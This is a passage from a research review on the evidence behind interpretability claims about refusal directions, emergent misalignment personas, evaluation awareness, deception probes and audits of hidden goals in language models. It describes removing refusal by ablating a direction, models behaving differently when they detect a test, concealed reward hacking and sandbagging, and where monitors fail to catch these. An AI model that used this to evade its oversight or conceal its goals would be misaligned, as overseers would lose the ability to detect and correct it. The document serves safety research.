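Agreement among methods also cannot make up for evidence of the wrong kind. Attention patterns, probes and automatic labels could all indicate that a network tracks grammar without showing that it uses the information they detect. It is sensible to first identify the study design a claim requires, and then look for agreement among methods that meet that requirement. A single ranking can't replace this process because different claims require different designs.

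The wording of the claim matters just as much. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* calls induction heads the gold standard in real models, and it grades the claim that two heads work together to copy from earlier text. The evidence for that claim is excellent. The broader claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning has held up much less well in training experiments such as HAPAX. A reader who remembered only that induction heads were graded "triangulated" could easily apply the grade to the broader claim.

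### Whether standards would slow the field

Interpretability is a young field, and many of its useful findings began as loose observations. Researchers might never publish such observations if they had to meet every requirement from the start. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that testing all five of their dimensions could take too many resources in large studies, and that human studies are slow. Standards could also favour familiar methods over new ones.

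Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that starting early would reveal disagreements. They answer the complaint that methods change too fast by saying that general approaches such as patching and steering are likely to last. However, the measures used to judge a method may not last. Automatic interpretability scores were a common benchmark for SAEs before Heap and colleagues found similar scores on random networks. A rule requiring a high score would have made weak evidence part of the official standard.

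This is a good argument against fixed thresholds, including the reliability of 0.7 that Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* sets for the third tier. It is a weaker one against disclosure. Requiring authors to name their ablation method, controls and scope would have made the name circuit easier to retest, whatever researchers later decided about faithfulness. It would also have taken little extra work, since the authors already had the information. The more demanding tests can wait until someone wants to rely on the claim, and exploratory work can be published as a proposal. Lin and Liu recognise that authors may fill in such disclosures mechanically, and they want reviewers to distinguish assumptions that a result could contradict from boilerplate.

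## Claims that an internal feature drives a harmful behaviour

Claims that an internal feature drives a harmful behaviour matter to developers because, if true, they could watch for the feature during training or suppress it before release. Researchers have made such claims about how chat models refuse harmful requests, why narrow training can make a model broadly malicious, and how models behave when they detect a test. The claim about narrow training has by far the most varied evidence.

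### Refusal and a single direction

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with harmful acts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They claimed that in each model, one direction in the activations controls whether the model refuses. To find it, they compared many candidate directions and kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of prompts.

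Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their test of sufficiency is weaker than the one for circuits because it leaves the rest of the network running, so it shows only that a larger value along the direction can trigger whatever produces refusals. In the Llama 2 models, removing the direction had much less effect when the prompt included the developer's default instructions. These models may therefore have another way to refuse, in which case the direction is not strictly necessary.

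Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate which claims different findings support. If changing an activation changes how often a model refuses, a researcher can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This result is not enough to show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will have the same effect with new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). A researcher might also find a change that would have made the model refuse a particular request it obeyed. Extending that finding to other requests would require an account of how the model's parts interact.

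Later studies challenged the claim that a single direction controls refusal. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, and that directions that look geometrically separate can still affect each other through later layers. In another 2025 study, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing. A direction found by comparing harmful with harmless requests could therefore combine harmfulness and refusal.

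*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included harmful requests, questions with missing information, tasks the model could not do, and questions that treated it as a person. Each category had its own direction. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles.

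Yet steering along any of these directions had almost the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused. A shared component could explain part of this, because if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving an activation 10 units along one also moves it 5 units along the other. This explains less for pairs that are nearly at right angles. Using SAEs, Joad and colleagues found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and other features specific to a topic or style.

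Removing directions revealed differences that steering had not. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 categories together suppressed refusals more broadly. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a few related directions strongly influence refusal in several chat models. It does not show that refusal works through only one direction, even for harmful requests alone.

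All of this evidence comes from finished models, which suits a claim about how they refuse now. Finding such directions in 13 models shows that they are common, but the study did not test whether models with a stronger direction refuse more reliably. None of these studies tracked or blocked the direction during safety training. Researchers could train several copies of a model to refuse, holding the refusal direction at its original level in some and a random direction in others. If the copies with the refusal direction held fixed still learned to refuse, safety training would not depend on that direction.

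### Narrow training and a malicious persona

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, meaning they trained it further, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

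The mechanistic claim is that a model learns to represent malicious characters during pretraining, and that narrow harmful training strengthens a feature for such a character. The stronger feature then produces bad behaviour on other subjects. Harmful training on code could therefore affect an answer about politics, because the character behaves badly on both subjects.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the original model's activations. They then took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned copies, added each to the original model, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

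The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed them. The researchers limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They ran these tests on the same 44 prompts they had used to select the features, which could exaggerate the effects.

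The rise in this feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two groups were trained on different data. Training on bad advice could strengthen the feature and separately make the model malicious, so the feature could separate the groups without causing the misalignment.

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5%, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice data and 75% of the code data. Monitoring the feature might therefore give an early warning. But because the feature can become more active without measurable misalignment, the claim that it drives misalignment needs to include a threshold or some additional cause.

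The ten features also had different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No misaligned copy's overall behaviour matched the behaviour produced by any single feature.

### The persona in other models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

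Removing persona directions from finished models has had a smaller effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had become misaligned through bad medical advice. Removing its persona direction reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left them at about 22%. Nadaf removed a small set of persona directions from a smaller Qwen model, which eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Other components may cause the remaining misalignment, or the removal may have been incomplete.

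Researchers can also reduce misalignment by steering with a direction they found without looking for a persona. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. The honesty direction may overlap with the persona, but this result shows why reducing misalignment by steering does not identify its cause.

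The studies disagree about how far different harmful datasets strengthen the same persona. In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that separately trained models converge on nearly the same misalignment direction. Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 among models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. After Drake and Eberstadt adjusted for this, the similarity between finance and sports fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Similarities between four kinds of bad training data ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for repeated runs on insecure code. Different datasets therefore probably strengthen a partly shared group of directions, so the term "the persona feature" is too specific.

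The claim also requires the persona to exist before the harmful training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and found directions for traits such as evil after only 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. An 8-billion-parameter model from another developer gave similar results. This is the order the claim predicts, but much else also forms early in pretraining.

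The model's state before fine-tuning may also affect where the misalignment appears. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations recorded before harmful fine-tuning could predict differences in the alignment scores of the model's answers afterwards.

### Blocking the persona during fine-tuning

Since the claim is about what training does, the most relevant test is to fine-tune a model while preventing the persona from growing stronger. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They selected 20 SAE features that could both cause and repair misalignment, then added a penalty to the training loss. For features that harmful training strengthens, it has the form

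$$L = L_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda \sum_k \max(0,\ z_k - z_k^{\text{original}})^2$$

averaged over the training text. Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model during training, and $z_k^{\text{original}}$ is its activity in an unchanged copy. If the activity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the feature adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the sum. If it falls, the feature adds nothing. Features that harmful training weakens have a penalty in the opposite direction.

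Ordinary training on bad financial advice made 40% of answers misaligned on prompts that were not used to choose the features. A strong penalty on those features reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. With a weaker penalty, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data, and incoherent answers increased by only 2.7 percentage points. The models remained almost as likely to give the narrow bad advice they had been trained on, so the penalty had not simply stopped them from learning. Penalising random features, or the features that had changed most, worked less well or not at all.

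Misalignment gradually returned when training continued, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then copied the original model's activations at the penalised layer into a relapsed model as it wrote its answers. The misalignment disappeared, which suggests that the relevant information still passed through that layer, but in features outside the chosen 20. A new search found more features that could steer misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. The original 20 therefore seem to be an easy route to misalignment, but not the only one.

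In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes selected directions during fine-tuning and restores them for testing. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral model. In their own version, they removed a single persona direction, and 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model still produced insecure code at a similar rate, 8.0% against 10.4%. They tested only one seed for each condition.

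Nadaf obtained a larger effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by removing several persona directions throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero across three seeds, while removing an equal number of random directions left them at 27.5%. Nadaf had identified the persona directions before any harmful training, so the training could not have created them. Adding these directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

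But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice in its training data. The intervention may have prevented it from playing any bad character, or from learning to give the bad advice at all. The measure of bad advice partly overlaps with the measure of misalignment, so the two results are hard to separate. The random directions may also have carried less of the network's usual activity, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for activity.

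Steering a model away from a persona direction during training can make it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model away from its persona direction while training it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average across three seeds. Steering along random directions produced misaligned answers 15.5% to 19.4% of the time.

They suggest that training compensated for the steering. Suppose the model fits its examples best when its activation along the persona direction is 3. If a researcher subtracts 2 at every step, the weights have to produce 5, and the activation stays at 5 when the steering stops. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues had applied the same logic in reverse, in a method called preventative steering. If the researcher adds 3 during training, the weights don't have to produce any of it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found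 that preventative steering gave a worse trade-off between preventing misalignment and preserving the narrow behaviour than their penalty did.

These opposite results are consistent with the claim, because both suggest that fine-tuning uses the persona direction to fit harmful examples. They also show that a developer could know the right direction and still choose a harmful intervention.

The amount of misalignment also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the figure was 0.3%, and the activations moved away from the persona direction. Checkpoints from the full training showed no temporary misalignment. The model could evidently learn the narrow task without strengthening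 the persona.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another explanation, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. To test this, it proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how the original model answers questionnaires in the role of various characters. If the model's usual assistant character still became malicious, the damage would not be necessary for misalignment.

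Training-time tests make the persona claim the best supported of the three, provided it is worded modestly. In several open models, strengthening persona-related features during harmful fine-tuning contributes to broad misalignment. The evidence does not show that one feature is responsible, or that the same process occurs in every model. A useful next study would fine-tune many copies of a model with different seeds and save frequent checkpoints, to test whether copies whose persona features rise earlier also become misaligned earlier. Using the same data for every copy would rule out differences in training data as an explanation.

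### Representations of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites reports of it in open models and in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the tests unreliable.

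A model's mentions of being tested, or a probe that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, show only that the model has relevant information. The mechanistic claim is that an internal representation of being tested changes how the model behaves. To support that claim, researchers have to change the representation without changing the prompt.

Hua and colleagues steered a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, along an internal direction. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), steering made the model behave more as it would in ordinary use, even though the prompt still contained a sign that it was a test. This is good evidence that the direction can control the behaviour in that model, but only indirect evidence about models not trained to behave differently during tests.

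*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares steering with changes to the prompt. The model produces a marker that researchers can use as a sign that it is treating a prompt as a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero on every dataset. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still face tests. Steering worked less well than changing the prompt, so the steering directions may have captured only part of what the prompts changed.

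Even a large steering effect would leave the cause uncertain. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* points out that a direction for evaluation awareness may overlap with directions that affect safety behaviour directly. Other researchers had found that steering vectors for various properties changed jailbreak success rates because the vectors overlapped with a refusal direction. The antiarrhythmic drugs posed the same problem, since they could affect survival in ways that did not involve the extra heartbeats.

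Suppose steering makes a model less aware that it is being tested and raises its rate of harmful answers from 5% to 15%. The increase could come entirely from the loss of awareness, or entirely from a weaker tendency to refuse. Observing that awareness and behaviour changed together does not distinguish between these explanations.

One control would be to remove the part of the steering vector that overlaps with known refusal directions and repeat the experiment. Another would be to apply the vector to prompts that the model already treats as ordinary use. Awareness could hardly fall further on those prompts, so a similar rise in harmful answers would suggest that the vector affects them directly. Neither control would rule out every overlap, because refusal involves several directions.

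Steering a feature may also produce an effect that isn't specific to that feature. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes steering GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with features related to scheming and with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Both sets of features raised evaluation awareness by a similar amount. A researcher who had tested only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming is specially connected to detecting tests.

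This claim is about what a finished model does, so the priority is a better-controlled intervention on ordinary finished models. Experiments during training would instead help show whether training models on tests they can recognise teaches them to behave differently outside those tests.

### The evidence side by side

The table places the three claims in Saphra's grid. A dash means that none of the studies described above provides that kind of evidence.

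| Evidence | One direction controls refusal | A persona feature causes emergent misalignment | A representation of being tested changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, observational | Directions distinguish harmful from harmless requests | Persona features are more active after harmful training | Models reveal awareness in their answers or activations |
| Finished model, correlational | – | The feature separates misaligned from aligned copies, but their training data differ | – |
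| Finished model, causal | Strong effects both ways, but several directions have them | Strong effects both ways, though removal is often incomplete | Steering works in model organisms but may affect behaviour directly |
| Development, observational | – | Persona directions form early in pretraining | – |
| Development, correlational | – | – | – |
| Development, causal | – | Blocking persona features reduces misalignment, but it can return | – |
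| Most useful missing experiment | Safety training with the direction blocked | Many sibling runs on the same harmful data | Steering that separates awareness from refusal |

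## Claims that a model is or is not hiding something

The claims about refusal, personas and test awareness begin with behaviour researchers have already seen. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know whether it has any undiscovered goals or habits. Ordinary testing may miss these if the model recognises the test. Barez and colleagues warn that standard safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) are not reliable against deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Researchers therefore hope to find hidden goals by examining activations.

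### Why absence is harder to show

One well-checked finding can establish that a model is hiding something, such as a tendency to favour Russia's interests. A search that finds nothing is evidence that a model has no hidden goal only if the search would probably have found one that was there.

Two numbers describe how good a search is. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of models with a hidden goal that it flags, and its specificity $c$ is the share of models without one that it passes. If the chance of a hidden goal was $p$ before the audit, the chance after a clean result is

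$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)c}$$

Suppose 500 of 10,000 models have a hidden goal, so $p$ is 5%, and an audit has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It misses 50 of the 500 and passes 9,025 of the other 9,500. Of the 9,075 models with a clean result, 50 (about 0.55%) have a hidden goal. The audit also flags 450 models with a hidden goal and 475 without one, so a flagged model is slightly more likely not to have a hidden goal than to have one.

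The clean result is reassuring only because the example assumes 90% sensitivity. Without an estimate of sensitivity, a developer whose audit found nothing cannot work out how much the risk has fallen.

### Deception probes

A deception probe scores each answer, and deceptive answers should score higher than honest ones. Researchers usually summarise its performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in some papers). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

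A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive answers if its alarm threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of the same width, and the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of honest answers raise an alarm. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 then catches half of the deceptive answers, and one with an AUROC of 0.80 catches about 13%.

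Early results were excellent. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported AUROCs above 0.99 for probes on models deliberately given a backdoor, a harmful behaviour set off by a particular trigger. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research trained probes on simple factual statements that a model processed while instructed to be honest or deceptive. These probes also detected models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a 2026 paper on what such probes measure, gives their AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probes sometimes fired on completely honest answers.

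Natarajan and colleagues tested this type of probe on ten datasets of answers from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They compared the original instructions with 23 pairs focused on particular behaviours, mostly types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The table gives the AUROC for four of the datasets and the average for all ten.

| Type of deception | Original instructions | Best of the 23 pairs |
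|---|---|---|
| Lies that the prompt explicitly requests | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberately poor performance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average over ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The scores in the right-hand column are biased upward because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing how every probe performed on it. The single probe that did best on a separate validation set averaged only 0.721. In experiments with synthetic data, however, probes matched in advance to a known type of deception often beat the original probe.

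The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. Wording explained almost the same share for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on examples from the dataset they were tested on reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers in those datasets. But the general-purpose probe often failed to detect this information, so a low score from that probe is poor evidence that a model is being honest.

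*Rift* (2026) found that deception probes transferred much more widely. Activations from different models are hard to compare directly, so the study described each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on one family of models could then detect lies in another. A probe trained only on English lies had an average AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The results across model families were mixed once the researchers controlled for length, so some of that transfer may have occurred because lies and honest answers differed in length.

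The two studies may both be right. Similar lies could look alike across many languages and models, even if concealing a fact and giving in to pressure look different within one model. A detector can become less accurate when the model, the prompts or the kind of deception changes.

An AUROC below 0.5, like the 0.374 in the table, means that the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes one way this can happen to probes for truth. If researchers train a probe only on cases in which the model's instructions prescribe the true answer, "true" and "prescribed" are the same label, and the probe could be tracking either. If the instructions later prescribe a lie, the labels become opposites and the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to one, so a score of 0.4 for truth is a score of 0.6 for the prescribed answer. The poor score shows only that the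 training examples did not separate truth from obedience, not that the model has stopped representing the truth. The usual controls for probes, such as comparison with an untrained network, would not reveal this confusion.

### Audits of planted goals

To measure an audit's sensitivity, researchers plant flaws in models, called model organisms, and ask auditors who do not know the flaws to find them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the way training scores its answers, and to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams found it. In another 2025 audit, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, access to models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough for auditors to identify which models were deliberately doing badly on tests.

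Human audits are difficult to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't audit the same model again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator instead. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as constant flattery, were conspicuous, while others, such as giving purely positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, appeared only in certain contexts. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, which made 56 models in all.

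The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool. The table shows some of the average success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
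| Text completion, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural, and only the tool in the last row uses the model's internals. Honesty steering did harm because models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Other internal tools were better. The five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. With the stricter concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

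Internal tools still made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in eight when it had an SAE. The SAE showed it features about regulation and criticism of government. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised the number to 14. Two of the behavioural tools raised it to 15.

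AuditBench therefore shows no general advantage for internal methods, but the comparison was not entirely even. The SAE and the oracle examined activations from 50 generic prompts, whereas the second model in the best behavioural tools could write new prompts in response to the investigator's hints. A behaviour that appears only in unusual contexts might leave little trace in activations from generic prompts. The investigator also failed to use some useful evidence. One model cheated at programming tasks by writing code only for the known test cases. The SAE found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable investigator might benefit more from the same tool.

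AuditBench also cannot measure specificity, which a claim of absence needs. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator knew there was something to find. A test for false accusations would have to include unaltered models and let the investigator conclude that a model was clean.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Success rates in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations with the stricter kind. The best tool, text completion, worked particularly well on the first group, succeeding 86.6% of the time, probably because those models had learned the behaviour from ordinary text. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training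 best approximates the difficulty of auditing a future frontier model.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A flaw that develops throughout training could be more diffuse. But planted flaws could be harder to find, because researchers often train the model to hide them, while a natural flaw might not be hidden.

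Some tools also need a copy of the model without the flaw, which may not exist if the flaw wasn't planted. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes experiments by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with two language models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. The researchers built an activation oracle from each model. Each oracle was poor at detecting the fixation of the model it came from but detected the other model's. When researchers plant a flaw, they can avoid this problem by building the oracle from a copy saved beforehand. If the flaw arose during the original training, every available copy may share it, and repeating an audit with the same oracle would repeat the same mistake.

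The table repeats the earlier calculation with different values for the audit's sensitivity to natural hidden goals, to show how much this uncertainty matters. The starting risk stays at 5% and the specificity at 95%.

| Sensitivity to natural goals | Missed, out of 500 | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 0.55% |
| 50% | 250 | 2.7% |
| 30% | 350 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 475 | 5.0% |

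An audit might find 90% of planted goals but only 30% of natural ones. Anyone who used the 90% figure to interpret a clean result would report a 0.55% risk of a hidden goal when the real risk was about 3.7%. If the audit's sensitivity were only 5%, it would flag models with and without hidden goals equally often, so a clean result would provide no information.

Researchers could narrow the gap by testing audits on natural flaws that others have already found. When users discover a flaw in a released model, the developer could give the model to auditors who have not heard about it. This would still leave out the flaws that users find hardest to notice. AuditBench could be a starting point for such a test, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks. The investigator may have found some of these, but the scoring counted only the planted behaviours.

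### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a claim of absence about frontier models. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that pervasively affects a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is very unlikely. The four supporting arguments concern experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the particular processes used to train the new models, and an assessment of the models' alignment.

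None of these four arguments relies on internal evidence alone. Findings from probes or SAEs would fit most naturally into the alignment assessment, as one kind of evidence among several. The report is more cautious about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, claiming that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is very unlikely. This caution makes sense because an assessment has more chances to catch a flaw that appears everywhere than one that needs a rare trigger.

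Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument for the evaluation group METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods were sensitive enough to detect a higher risk if there were one.

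The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they added no internal evidence of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. Some examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

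Internal evidence was thus not the main basis for METR's agreement. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is low-risk whatever its goals, so there is no need to read those goals from its activations. But this argument gets weaker as models become more capable. It also rests partly on a claim of absence, that the model is not hiding what it can do. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its analysis, that covert capabilities may be stronger and evaluation awareness more widespread than it believes. The audit by Taylor and colleagues shows why covert capabilities are difficult to rule out from behaviour.

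METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March in its review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which the model's awareness of being tested might have reduced. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of outside groups "verifying" companies' safety claims, because companies do not yet make claims structured clearly enough to verify.

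### Whether a monitor needs a true mechanism

On the pragmatic view that Neel Nanda and colleagues set out in 2025, a developer choosing a deception monitor should care more about how many lies it catches and how many false alarms it raises than about whether it has found the network's real mechanism for lying. Alex John London makes a similar argument about medical AI.

The probe results partly support this view. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception were nearly perfect on nine of ten datasets, though nobody had established what they were tracking. If a developer knows which lies to expect and can keep checking a sample of the monitor's decisions, measured performance may be enough.

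Joshi and colleagues question whether such performance will transfer to new conditions. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a model with a hidden goal and one without it may give the same answers and trigger the same probes until they face a situation where the goal matters. Tests that never create such a situation cannot distinguish the two models, however many times researchers run them.

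A monitor for lying can fail by tracking something that only correlates with lying. Suppose the lies in a test set average 80 words and the honest answers average 40. A probe that tracks length would get a high AUROC and would keep working as long as lies stayed longer, but it would fail on a model that lied briefly. Testing it on more examples of the original kind would not reveal this. Researchers can discover the problem without a complete account of how the model lies, by testing the probe on examples in which length and honesty vary separately.

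This suggests a compromise between the two positions. A developer can use a monitor without knowing its mechanism, but should rule out the alternative explanations that would make it fail in the intended use. This is feasible when the developer can list the likely differences between testing and use, such as length, language or type of deception. Ruling out alternatives is much harder when the claim is that a model has no hidden goal of any kind, because the goal could depend on a difference nobody has thought to test.

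Testing a method on flaws that played no part in its development gives some idea of how it would handle unexpected ones. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 models that covered six of the 14 planted behaviours, so success on the other eight is a fairer guide to this than success on those six.
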